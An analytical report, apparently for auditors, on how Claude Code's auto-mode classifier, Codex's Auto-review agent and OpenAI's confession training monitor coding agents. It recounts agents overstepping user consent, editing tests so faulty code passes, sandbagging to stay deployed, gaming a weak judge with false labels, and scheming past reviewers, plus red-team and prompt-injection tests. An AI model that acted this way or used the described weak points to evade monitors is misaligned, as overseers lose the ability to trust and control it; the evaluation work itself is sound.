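Claude Code can give part of a job to a *subagent*, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instructions appear where a user's would, so the classifier could treat anything the main agent asked for as authorised by the user. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts. It then checks the subagent's actions in the usual way and reviews all of its work at the end, because hostile text may have hijacked the subagent along the way. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code still passes the subagent's report to the main agent and only attaches a warning.

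When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive denials, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying until something got through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. These figures are likely too high because real attempts are not independent, and the classifier will probably reject a close copy of a blocked action for the same reason.

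In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that the agent continues working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This is convenient for someone who leaves a job running overnight, but it removes the limit when nobody is watching. Claude Code is more cautious when a fault prevents the classifier from reaching a verdict. It blocks the action, so the fault isn't mistaken for a clean record.

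### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help went further than the user wanted. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
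| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms. Out of 10,000 calls, the first stage would wrongly flag about 850, and the second would clear all but about 40 of those. But the second stage also clears some real violations that the first stage caught, which raises the miss rates.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three miss and false-alarm figures for an auditor, but it rests on only about nine misses. For a sample this small, Wilson's formula gives a better interval than the usual plus-or-minus calculation:

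(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses runs from about 9% to 30%. The count of nine misses is approximate. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%, so the percentages may be averages over several runs.

The interval also does not account for two possible biases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no violations that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, and a classifier usually scores better on data used to design it than on new data.

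The figure for invented leaks is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it covers a different kind of violation and is weak evidence of how the classifier handles an agent that deletes the wrong branch.

### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might respond with a force-push. The classifier would detect the force-push but approve it because the user's instruction seemed to cover it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

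This kind of violation is hard to test for because the same command can be allowed in one conversation and forbidden in another. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on it in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not, and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the violations among these actions.

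Low coverage accounts for part of this. The classifier examined only 160 of the 253 actions, or 63.2%, because the rest were file edits that the second tier approves automatically. It missed 70.3% of the violations it did examine. The formula for the share of violations caught gives 0.632 × (1 − 0.703), or about 19%, which matches the overall result.

Ji and colleagues point out that their 81.0% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Reasonable people might also dispute some of their verdicts about what an ambiguous request permits. But the classifier also blocked 31.9% of the allowed actions it examined, so on these requests it seems to have had trouble telling allowed actions from disallowed ones, rather than simply leaning towards permission.

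### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic accepts that a 17% miss rate could be worse than careful manual review. In August 2026, it argued that auto mode should be the default because most manual review is not careful.

Anthropic paid for a study that compared how often people and auto mode stop dangerous commands. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

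| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers became less attentive during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, and because they were swapped into sessions at random, they were also likely to be unrelated to the user's request, which made them easier for the classifier to recognise. The study supports a comparison between auto mode and bored reviewers on blatant violations, but not between auto mode and a programmer protecting a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes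 changes to live systems themselves.

The table also shows that a second check by the same testers would have added little. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, about 5%. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. An auditor who multiplied the two miss rates as if they were independent would expect 100 commands to get past both, but 110 did.

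Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

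This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the tester study. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grading model could also be biased towards auto mode. If it misclassifies consent in the same way as the classifier, it will miss the violations that the classifier let through, a common-cause miss. Human graders who did not know which mode each session had used could have tested for this.

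Customers' experience is harder still to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's customer report, describes how the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 1 − 0.996^26, or about 10%, chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto would have to check which denials were correct to know whether they are evidence of the classifier's usefulness.

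### Apollo's held-out attacks

Anthropic also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

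Machine-learning researchers call this second set *held-out*. It is needed because Anthropic could have eliminated every miss on the shared attacks by adding a rule for each one, without making the classifier better at recognising new attacks. On the held-out set, the revised classifier caught about half the attacks that the original had missed and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks that Anthropic could not have prepared for.

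Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so the rate for new attacks may be a little higher. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, it would miss 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 7.8%, of them after the changes.

Neither figure measures how often the classifier misses violations in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic gives this warning about the 7%. Real violations may be easier to catch, because agents rarely try to deceive anyone, or harder, if many of them depend on the meaning of an ambiguous request. The figures may not apply even to other deliberate attacks, because the same people produced both the held-out set and the shared one, and another team might think of different attacks. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for these tests, so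 a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from blocking more actions in general.

The test nevertheless follows a sound procedure that an external auditor could copy. The auditor would write the attacks, withhold some from the developer, and measure the effect of the repairs on the withheld attacks. The next round would need new attacks, because a developer that has learned which withheld attacks succeeded can prepare for them.

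Publication was less independent than the testing, because the miss rates were reported by Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and some general lessons, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as a user's consent, but gives no numerical results. Neither company states in its account who paid for the testing. Apollo also has commercial interests here, since it invites other developers to commission similar tests and, as Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* shows, sells its own monitor that works with Claude Code. An external auditor who wanted to rely on the 7% would need to get the results directly from Apollo.

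### Claude Code compared with Codex

Anthropic commissioned another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing text designed to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its automatic reviewer switched on, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

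These figures compare two products, including the models inside them, so they are very weak evidence about the two checkers. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. In Codex, turning on the reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Codex's reviewer works than that Claude Code's classifier does.

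Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection instead of the protected ones the two companies supply. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The comparison is still of some use, but it covers only particular versions in July 2026, and the company that came out ahead paid for it.

Even with no successful attacks in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way, and with only 72 independent trials the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks of the kind tested. Later in August, the software developer Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, drew attention to an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who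 claimed that it worked against auto mode 80% of the time. Rehberger was searching for a way past this particular system, and a test with a fixed set of scenarios includes no such search.

The auto mode classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate, and by default it now runs on Claude Sonnet 5. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company noted that its published data were specifically for Claude Code. In the other apps, the agent may take different actions and users may phrase their requests differently, so an auditor would have to measure coverage and the miss rate again.

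## The reviewer agent in Codex

Codex relies first on its sandbox, which the computer's operating system enforces. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project, but it must ask for approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Until April 2026, users had to answer these requests themselves or switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI introduced that month, sends the requests to a second agent instead.

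OpenAI had much the same trouble with manual approval as Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched to Full Access, approved commands they did not understand, or wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which comes close to allowing everything, since a Python program can do almost anything its user can. According to APPSO's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, automatic review could use up 2% to 10% of a subscriber's allowance until OpenAI made it free in October 2026 for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account.

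### How the reviewer handles a request

Suppose a user asks Codex to update the prices in an online shop. The price file is in the project folder, so Codex edits it without the reviewer seeing the change. Codex then needs to download a currency converter, and because the sandbox blocks the network, this request goes to the reviewer. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists other requests that go to the reviewer, such as those to change files outside the project, open a new website or use certain connected apps.

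The reviewer decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. If it approves, Codex continues. If it denies the request, Codex passes the reasons to the main agent and instructs it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user.

The reviewer reads a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls with their results. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can therefore check whether a job ID came from a list of the user's own jobs, but it may also read a persuasive excuse from the agent or an instruction planted in a web page. Anthropic's classifier did worse on real violations when it read everything. Trębacz and colleagues report no similar comparison for Codex, so it is unknown whether its reviewer would do better if it read less.

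Codex stops the agent if the reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed, while the agent is responding to a single message. A user can approve a denied action, which lets the agent retry that exact action once. The reviewer still examines the retry, with the user's approval as part of the context, and can deny it again if its instructions don't allow users to authorize that kind of action.

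### The case for a separate reviewer

One of OpenAI's two reasons for separating the roles is that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task. This is plausible, but Trębacz and colleagues do not test it by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with the main agent's own.

The other reason is that a decision made in a separate model call is easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. This is probably the greater advantage for an auditor, who can test the reviewer on a thousand prepared requests without first having to lead the main agent into a violation for each one.

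The reviewer may share the agent's blind spots even though their roles are separate. In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, another OpenAI model, set to reason only briefly. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what the user wanted. An auditor could ask how many more violations a stronger reviewer would catch and how much delay it would add.

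### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, never reviewed | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Auto-review reduced this to three, a 240-fold drop that fits OpenAI's general estimate of about 200-fold. The proportions depend on the work and on how a company sets up the sandbox.

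Some or all of the seven denials may be false alarms. In a separate measurement, OpenAI sampled real requests that users had approved, and the reviewer denied 0.9% of them. If the users were right to approve those requests, the same rate of false alarms would produce six or seven denials in 720 reviews with no violations. The four "safer" routes also need checking. An agent that continues inside the sandbox after a denial does not go back to the reviewer, so someone would have to read the session to find out whether the agent had given up on the forbidden result.

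The larger uncertainty is about the 9,280 actions the reviewer never saw. Suppose it catches 90% of the violations it examines and Codex commits 100 violations. The reviewer would catch 90 if all of them crossed the sandbox boundary but only 9 if 90 of them stayed inside, and a test of the reviewer would show the same 90% catch rate in both cases.

Codex can break a user's rules in ordinary ways without leaving the sandbox. For example, a user might tell it to fix a program without changing the tests, and Codex might edit the tests until the faulty program passes. The tests are in the project folder, so Codex does not need permission to change them, and Auto-review receives no request to judge.

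OpenAI argues that the sandbox lets users rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions, and the argument is strong for some kinds of harm. With the network off, an agent that reads a password cannot send it anywhere directly, and a request to turn the network on would go to the reviewer. By default, the sandbox also blocks direct changes to the project's version history and to Codex's own settings.

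OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible. The agent can read sensitive files elsewhere on the computer, because ordinary programming tools need broad access to files. It can also plant harmful code in the project, and other software may later run that code outside the sandbox. Because the other software runs the code, Codex makes no request for the reviewer to deny.

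Some of Codex's own commands also run outside the sandbox without review. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) explains that its rules allow this for common, harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change. The company recommends narrow rules of this kind, along with a sandbox that covers routine work, to reduce the number of reviews. That is sensible, since reviewing thousands of trivial requests takes time and achieves little. However, denials can then fall because fewer actions reach the reviewer, even if the agent behaves no better.

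### The April 2026 results

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on real requests and on several sets of artificial ones.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% had at least one denial |

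The 99.1% approval rate measures convenience. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Because violations are rare, the rate would also change little if the reviewer became far better or worse at catching them. If ten requests in 10,000 were violations, catching all of them instead of none would lower the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

The approval rate gives a rough idea of the false-alarm rate, which would be 0.9% if every request that users approved was acceptable. But users approve some dangerous commands, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved more than 86% of the ones they saw. Some of the denials in the reviewer's 0.9% may therefore be correct, and some of its approvals may repeat the user's mistake.

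The other results do measure detection, including the 90.3% for unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The implied miss rate of 9.7% is lower than the 17% Anthropic reported for its classifier, but Anthropic used 52 real actions and OpenAI used synthetic ones. Trębacz and colleagues also give no sample sizes. The 90.3% could be 28 out of 31 or 903 out of 1,000. By Wilson's formula, the first would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 75% to 97%, and the second with about 88% to 92%.

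The detection rate for prompt injection depends a good deal on which attack categories are counted. The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI reports only in a footnote that detection fell to 90.2% when it added the remaining categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. Because the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%, the reviewer must have missed more than 9.8% of the added cases, or about 19% if they made up half of the full set.

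OpenAI says the reviewer allowed these cases mostly because they were not serious enough to deny, and that its researchers often agreed. That may well be right, since a test set can easily include trivial deletions labelled as attacks. But researchers who recheck only the misses will find only the labelling mistakes that count against the reviewer. They should also recheck the denials, preferably without knowing the reviewer's verdicts.

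The MonitoringBench figure describes whole sessions. OpenAI counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions, even if the rejected action was not the harmful one. A longer session is more likely to count as caught because it has more actions the reviewer might reject. If each action had an independent 0.9% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session with 50 reviewed actions would have about a 36% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.991^50). An auditor would want to know how many harmless sessions of the same length the reviewer flagged.

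The Trajectory Labs comparison that Anthropic commissioned does not give the reviewer's miss rate either. Full Access mode has neither the sandbox nor the reviewer, so both could have contributed to the fall in successful attacks.

### What Auto-review does not protect against

OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security. In its own tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company is working on these weaknesses but does not expect this kind of system ever to offer certainty.

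OpenAI also says that Auto-review is not a defence against *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning, where such a plan might show. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other safeguards for this risk, including monitoring that reasoning, and OpenAI runs a separate monitoring system for its own coding agents. The April results are therefore evidence about overeager agents and outside attackers, but not a basis for trusting an agent that is trying to get past the reviewer.

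### What an external auditor could test

OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default instructions and the code that connects Codex to the reviewer. An auditor can use these to trace a request from the main agent to the final decision, as accountants do in a walkthrough. But companies can replace part of the instructions, and users can set their own where the company has not. So the auditor needs the instructions that were in force during the period under audit and a record of who changed them.

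The published code does not identify which model makes the decisions. Vaughan (2026), a software practitioner, noted in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* that OpenAI replaced the name "gpt-5.4" in the code with "codex-auto-review" on April 16. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking. A general name like this lets a company switch models without changing the published code. Auditors would find it hard to apply the PCAOB's benchmarking rule for unchanged programs unless OpenAI disclosed every change of model.

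OpenAI has changed the reviewer's settings since April. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a release on August 5 introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the April results, which are weak evidence about a later version. An auditor would have to run new tests, with planted violations and their harmless twins, on the version the company uses.

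Codex can export logs of approval decisions, tool results, network events and, if the company turns this on, the user's prompts. Without the prompts, nobody can judge whether the user authorised an action. With these records, an auditor could re-perform the reviewer's work by having people decide a sample of approvals again without seeing the original verdicts. Sessions that Codex stopped after three consecutive denials also deserve attention, because the agent probably kept pursuing something the reviewer considered dangerous. At a denial rate of about 1%, the chance of three denials in a row would be one in a million if they were independent.

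By default, the reviewer's transcripts stay on the user's computer, where the user could delete them. Logs on a company server are harder for the user to tamper with, but the company could still alter or delete them. OpenAI describes neither as tamper-evident, so the auditor would need an independent way to establish that the records are complete.

The auditor would also have to test the sandbox by attempting forbidden changes and connections. The results would be clear, because the sandbox either blocks an attempt or lets it through. These tests cannot show whether the agent broke its policy in ways the sandbox permits, so someone also has to read a sample of the 9,280 unreviewed actions. If the auditor read 299 of them, chosen at random, and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 93 violations, or thirteen times the number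 of actions the reviewer denied.

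## Models trained to report their own violations

The classifier in Claude Code and the reviewer in Codex work from a record of what the agent did, so they have to infer information the agent may already have. If Codex edits a test so that a faulty program passes, the steps that led to the edit are still in its context, and a truthful self-report would save a checker most of its work. But training mostly rewards models for answers that look good, which does little to encourage reporting violations and sometimes encourages hiding them. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method, which they call *confessions*, for training models to report their violations.

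### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a second output that the model produces after its answer. A system message, an instruction from the operator rather than the user, prompts the model to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then judges whether the answer met each of them and names any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

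OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations. In this method, a *reward model* scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for an ordinary answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, and a model can sometimes raise it by bluffing. For example, OpenAI had earlier found that some training data rewarded a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. If admitting a violation lowered the answer's score, the model would learn not to admit violations.

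A separate reward model therefore scores the confession, and only for honesty. It considers whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the verdicts are accurate and whether the report mentions the uncertainties. This score never affects the score for the main answer. A model that cheats on a coding test and admits it keeps the reward for passing the test and earns another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect the reward for turning themselves in and keep the proceeds as well. (Some theoretical models of auditing also give an agent credit for disclosure.)

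*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, reports that OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from those it used for ordinary tasks. The judge scores how well the evidence supports the confession, so it does not need to know whether the answer actually complied. A developer that already knew which answers complied could simply penalise the violations. Because the judge does not need this information, OpenAI can also add confessions to any training task instead of building special traps.

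In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence of the letter "(12)" or "(18)", whether or not the number was right. A grader that relied on the labels would have accepted the letter.

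In its confession, the model assessed each objective separately. It concluded that the letter described the sport and the chef's first impression of it, and quoted the relevant sentences. It also concluded that the letter did not comply with the requirement for alternating sentence lengths, because the first sentence was labeled as having 12 words but did not seem to. (OpenAI published the letter in translation, so readers cannot check the original counts.) A few lines of ordinary code could have caught this violation with less computation. Confessions would be more valuable for rules that code cannot check, but those confessions are also harder to verify.

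### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to induce misbehaviour, and gives one headline result: averaged across these tests, the probability that the model did not comply with its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. This is a *joint* miss rate, because it counts two things happening together. The miss rate an auditor needs is *conditional*, meaning the share of violations that the model leaves unconfessed. The two are related by

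P(violates and does not confess) = P(violates) × P(does not confess, given a violation)

The same 4.4% can therefore describe a very good checker or a poor one, depending on how often the model broke the rules.

| Share of answers that violate | Share of violations left unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 44% |

The business news site Quartz reported that when the model breaks the rules, it fails to confess about 4.4% of the time. That figure would be right only if every answer in the tests had broken the rules.

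Secondary accounts of the paper give some of the missing detail. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed to at least half of its violations. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* puts the average probability of a confession at 74.3%. If this is the average share of violations confessed, the model left 25.7% unconfessed, nearly six times the headline figure.

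Both numbers can be correct. Suppose a model violates its instructions in 90% of its answers on one test and hides 2% of those violations, while on another it violates them in 5% of its answers and hides 60%. The joint rates, or the shares of all answers that contain a hidden violation, are 1.8% and 3%, which average 2.4%. The conditional rates, 2% and 60%, average 31%. If the tests are the same size and the auditor pools all the violations, the model hides about 5% of them. A test with few violations hardly affects the joint rate, even if the model hides most of them, and rare violations are often the ones an auditor cares about.

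For the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, the DeepLearning.AI article gives all four outcomes.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all cases and failed to confess the hallucination in 2.9% of all cases, a miss rate of about 7%. It gave sound answers in 53.2% of all cases and falsely confessed after them in 11% of all cases, a false-alarm rate of about 21%. Hallucinations and sound answers add up to only 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the gap. If all the remaining cases were unconfessed hallucinations, the miss rate would be about 16%.

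The false alarms would be a serious problem. The technology news site VentureBeat suggests sending an answer to a human reviewer whenever the confession indicates a violation or high uncertainty. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, the paying agent's million actions a year would produce more than 200,000 unnecessary reviews. The real number could be far lower, because the agent's rules are probably clearer than the line between a fact and a half-remembered fact, but the operator would have to measure it.

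### Training against a judge that could not count

A confession is only useful if training does not also teach the model to deceive the judge that scores it. OpenAI tested this with tasks that again set the number of words in each sentence. It deliberately used a weak judge, an older or smaller model that was bad at counting words, to score both the answers and the confessions.

The model learned to exploit the judge. It labelled its sentences with the numbers the user had asked for, and the judge accepted some of the labels as correct. The answers therefore seemed to become more accurate, but a stronger evaluator found they were becoming less accurate.

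The same weak judge scored the confessions, but by the end of training the model admitted to nearly all of its failures to comply. Barak and colleagues explain that the judge could not reliably find a wrong count on its own but could easily confirm one that the confession pointed out.

A model that fails almost every time could score well by always confessing, so the result also depends on what the tested model reported when it complied. Barak and colleagues found that the confessions were accurate in those cases too, and more accurate than the judge's verdicts on the answers. That largely rules out indiscriminate confession as the explanation.

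The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from confession training, because OpenAI did not repeat it with a model that learned to fool the judge but received no reward for confessing. Such a model might also have admitted the false labels when asked, since an honest answer would have carried no penalty. The task was also an easy test of the theory, because anyone can recount a sentence once they know which one is wrong. An agent's confession that it had interpreted a contract too generously would be much harder to confirm.

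### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way for a model to get a high score on its confession, though they do not claim that the judge is impossible to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them is more likely to succeed. When the model is then asked to confess, it might again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie. But it can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if the judge accepts that account more than 50% of the time, the honest confession scores higher on average.

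Training generally rewards honesty if the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial. This is plausible for blatant cheating, where the model can identify what it did and point to the line of code. The model should be able to supply more evidence for more deliberate violations.

Subtle violations are harder to train a model to report. Suppose an agent has altered a measurement in a way the judge would notice only 1% of the time, and an honest confession would be so technical that the judge would reject it as inaccurate 10% of the time. A denial would succeed 99% of the time and an honest confession 90%, so training would teach the model to deny the violation, or to admit minor faults and leave out the serious one.

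The developer could penalize concealment more heavily. Suppose an accepted report earns 1 point, honesty earns 0.9 points on average, and a concealed violation loses *L* points if the judge discovers it. If the judge discovers it 1% of the time, denial earns 0.99 − 0.01*L* on average, so honesty scores higher only when *L* is greater than 9. If the judge discovers it just 0.1% of the time, *L* must exceed 99. A heavy penalty therefore works while the judge has some chance of discovering the violation, but the penalty needed becomes impractically large as that chance approaches zero. Giving the judge more time to investigate than the model had to act would raise the chance.

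To lie successfully, a model also has to predict which lies the judge will believe. If it cannot do this well, telling the truth is safer, and current models probably cannot in most situations. As models improve, they may predict the judge better. Training would then reward reports that convince the judge, which match the truth only where the judge can tell the difference. The argument is therefore strongest for obvious violations by a model no more capable than its judge, and auditors should be reluctant to extend it to one that is much more capable than the judge.

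A model also loses its incentive to be honest if the developer penalizes it for what it confesses. ML Safety Newsletter warns that training a model to stop whatever behaviour it confesses to could produce either a well-behaved, honest model or a badly behaved one that stops confessing. The number of confessions would fall in either case. An auditor relying on confessions should therefore ask whether the developer has ever used them to train the model's main answers, and should look for evidence in the training records.

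### More honest or more precise

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. A separate judge sorted the confessions by whether they named the bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out, or denied it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of its reports were already right. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the failure outright and less likely to say it was unsure.

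A clear admission is useful to an auditor because it is easier to act on than a doubt. But these results are weak evidence that the training overcomes a motive to lie. OpenAI chose the tests to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, not to tempt the model to conceal it afterwards, and the untrained model was already fairly forthcoming. The training may mainly have made its reports more thorough. A better test would use situations in which an untrained model lies when asked about its conduct, and check whether training stops the lying.

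One test, on *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), showed an apparent decline. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and after training it was less likely to confess fully. Barak and colleagues read the reports and found that most of the failures were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold. The confession was more explicit in a similar case described by VentureBeat, in which the model was told that a high score would erase its knowledge and confessed to sabotaging half of its answers. To tell an honest error from gaming, an auditor needs to know why the model gave wrong answers, as well as that it did.

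According to OpenAI, almost all the violations that the model failed to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid violations deliberately, but it also means that confessions can miss mistakes the model does not recognise. For example, a payment agent that misreads 9.000 euros (nine thousand) as nine euros will repeat the mistake in its confession, because the same model makes the payment and writes the confession.

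Having the same model answer and confess also has an advantage, because the model can draw on the internal processing that produced its answer, including parts it never put into words. In OpenAI's tests, confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer. Barak and colleagues do not know how much this internal access helps, because they have yet to compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. Until someone does, an auditor should be careful with planted violations. Pasting someone else's violation into the conversation tests whether the model can recognise a violation, but not whether it can draw on the processing behind its own. To test that, the auditor would have to get the model to commit the violation itself.

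A fixed format also limits a confession to the kinds of fault the format covers, while a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may find faults nobody thought to ask about. In early comparisons by Barak and colleagues, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to confessions because the tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions were not designed to report.

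### Agents that report while they act

A confession comes after the answer, which may be too late if the agent has already sent the money. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report themselves during the task by calling a tool named report_scheming(). The method is meant for scheming, which Auto-review does not protect against.

The training relied on a known weakness of language models rather than trying to make the agents honest or change their goals. Once a model has learned a pattern, it tends to continue it, even when its developer would like it to stop. If training makes the report a natural continuation of covert misbehaviour, it may be hard for the agent to misbehave without reporting it.

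Lee and colleagues built the training data from 45 artificial environments in which an agent had a main task from a user and secret instructions to pursue a second one. For instance, an agent might pay a company's invoices while sending its supplier list to a competitor. A labeller who knew the secret task marked each tool call that served it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool alongside each one. After filtering, about 400 pairs of contrasting runs remained for each model, and the researchers trained the models to imitate these runs.

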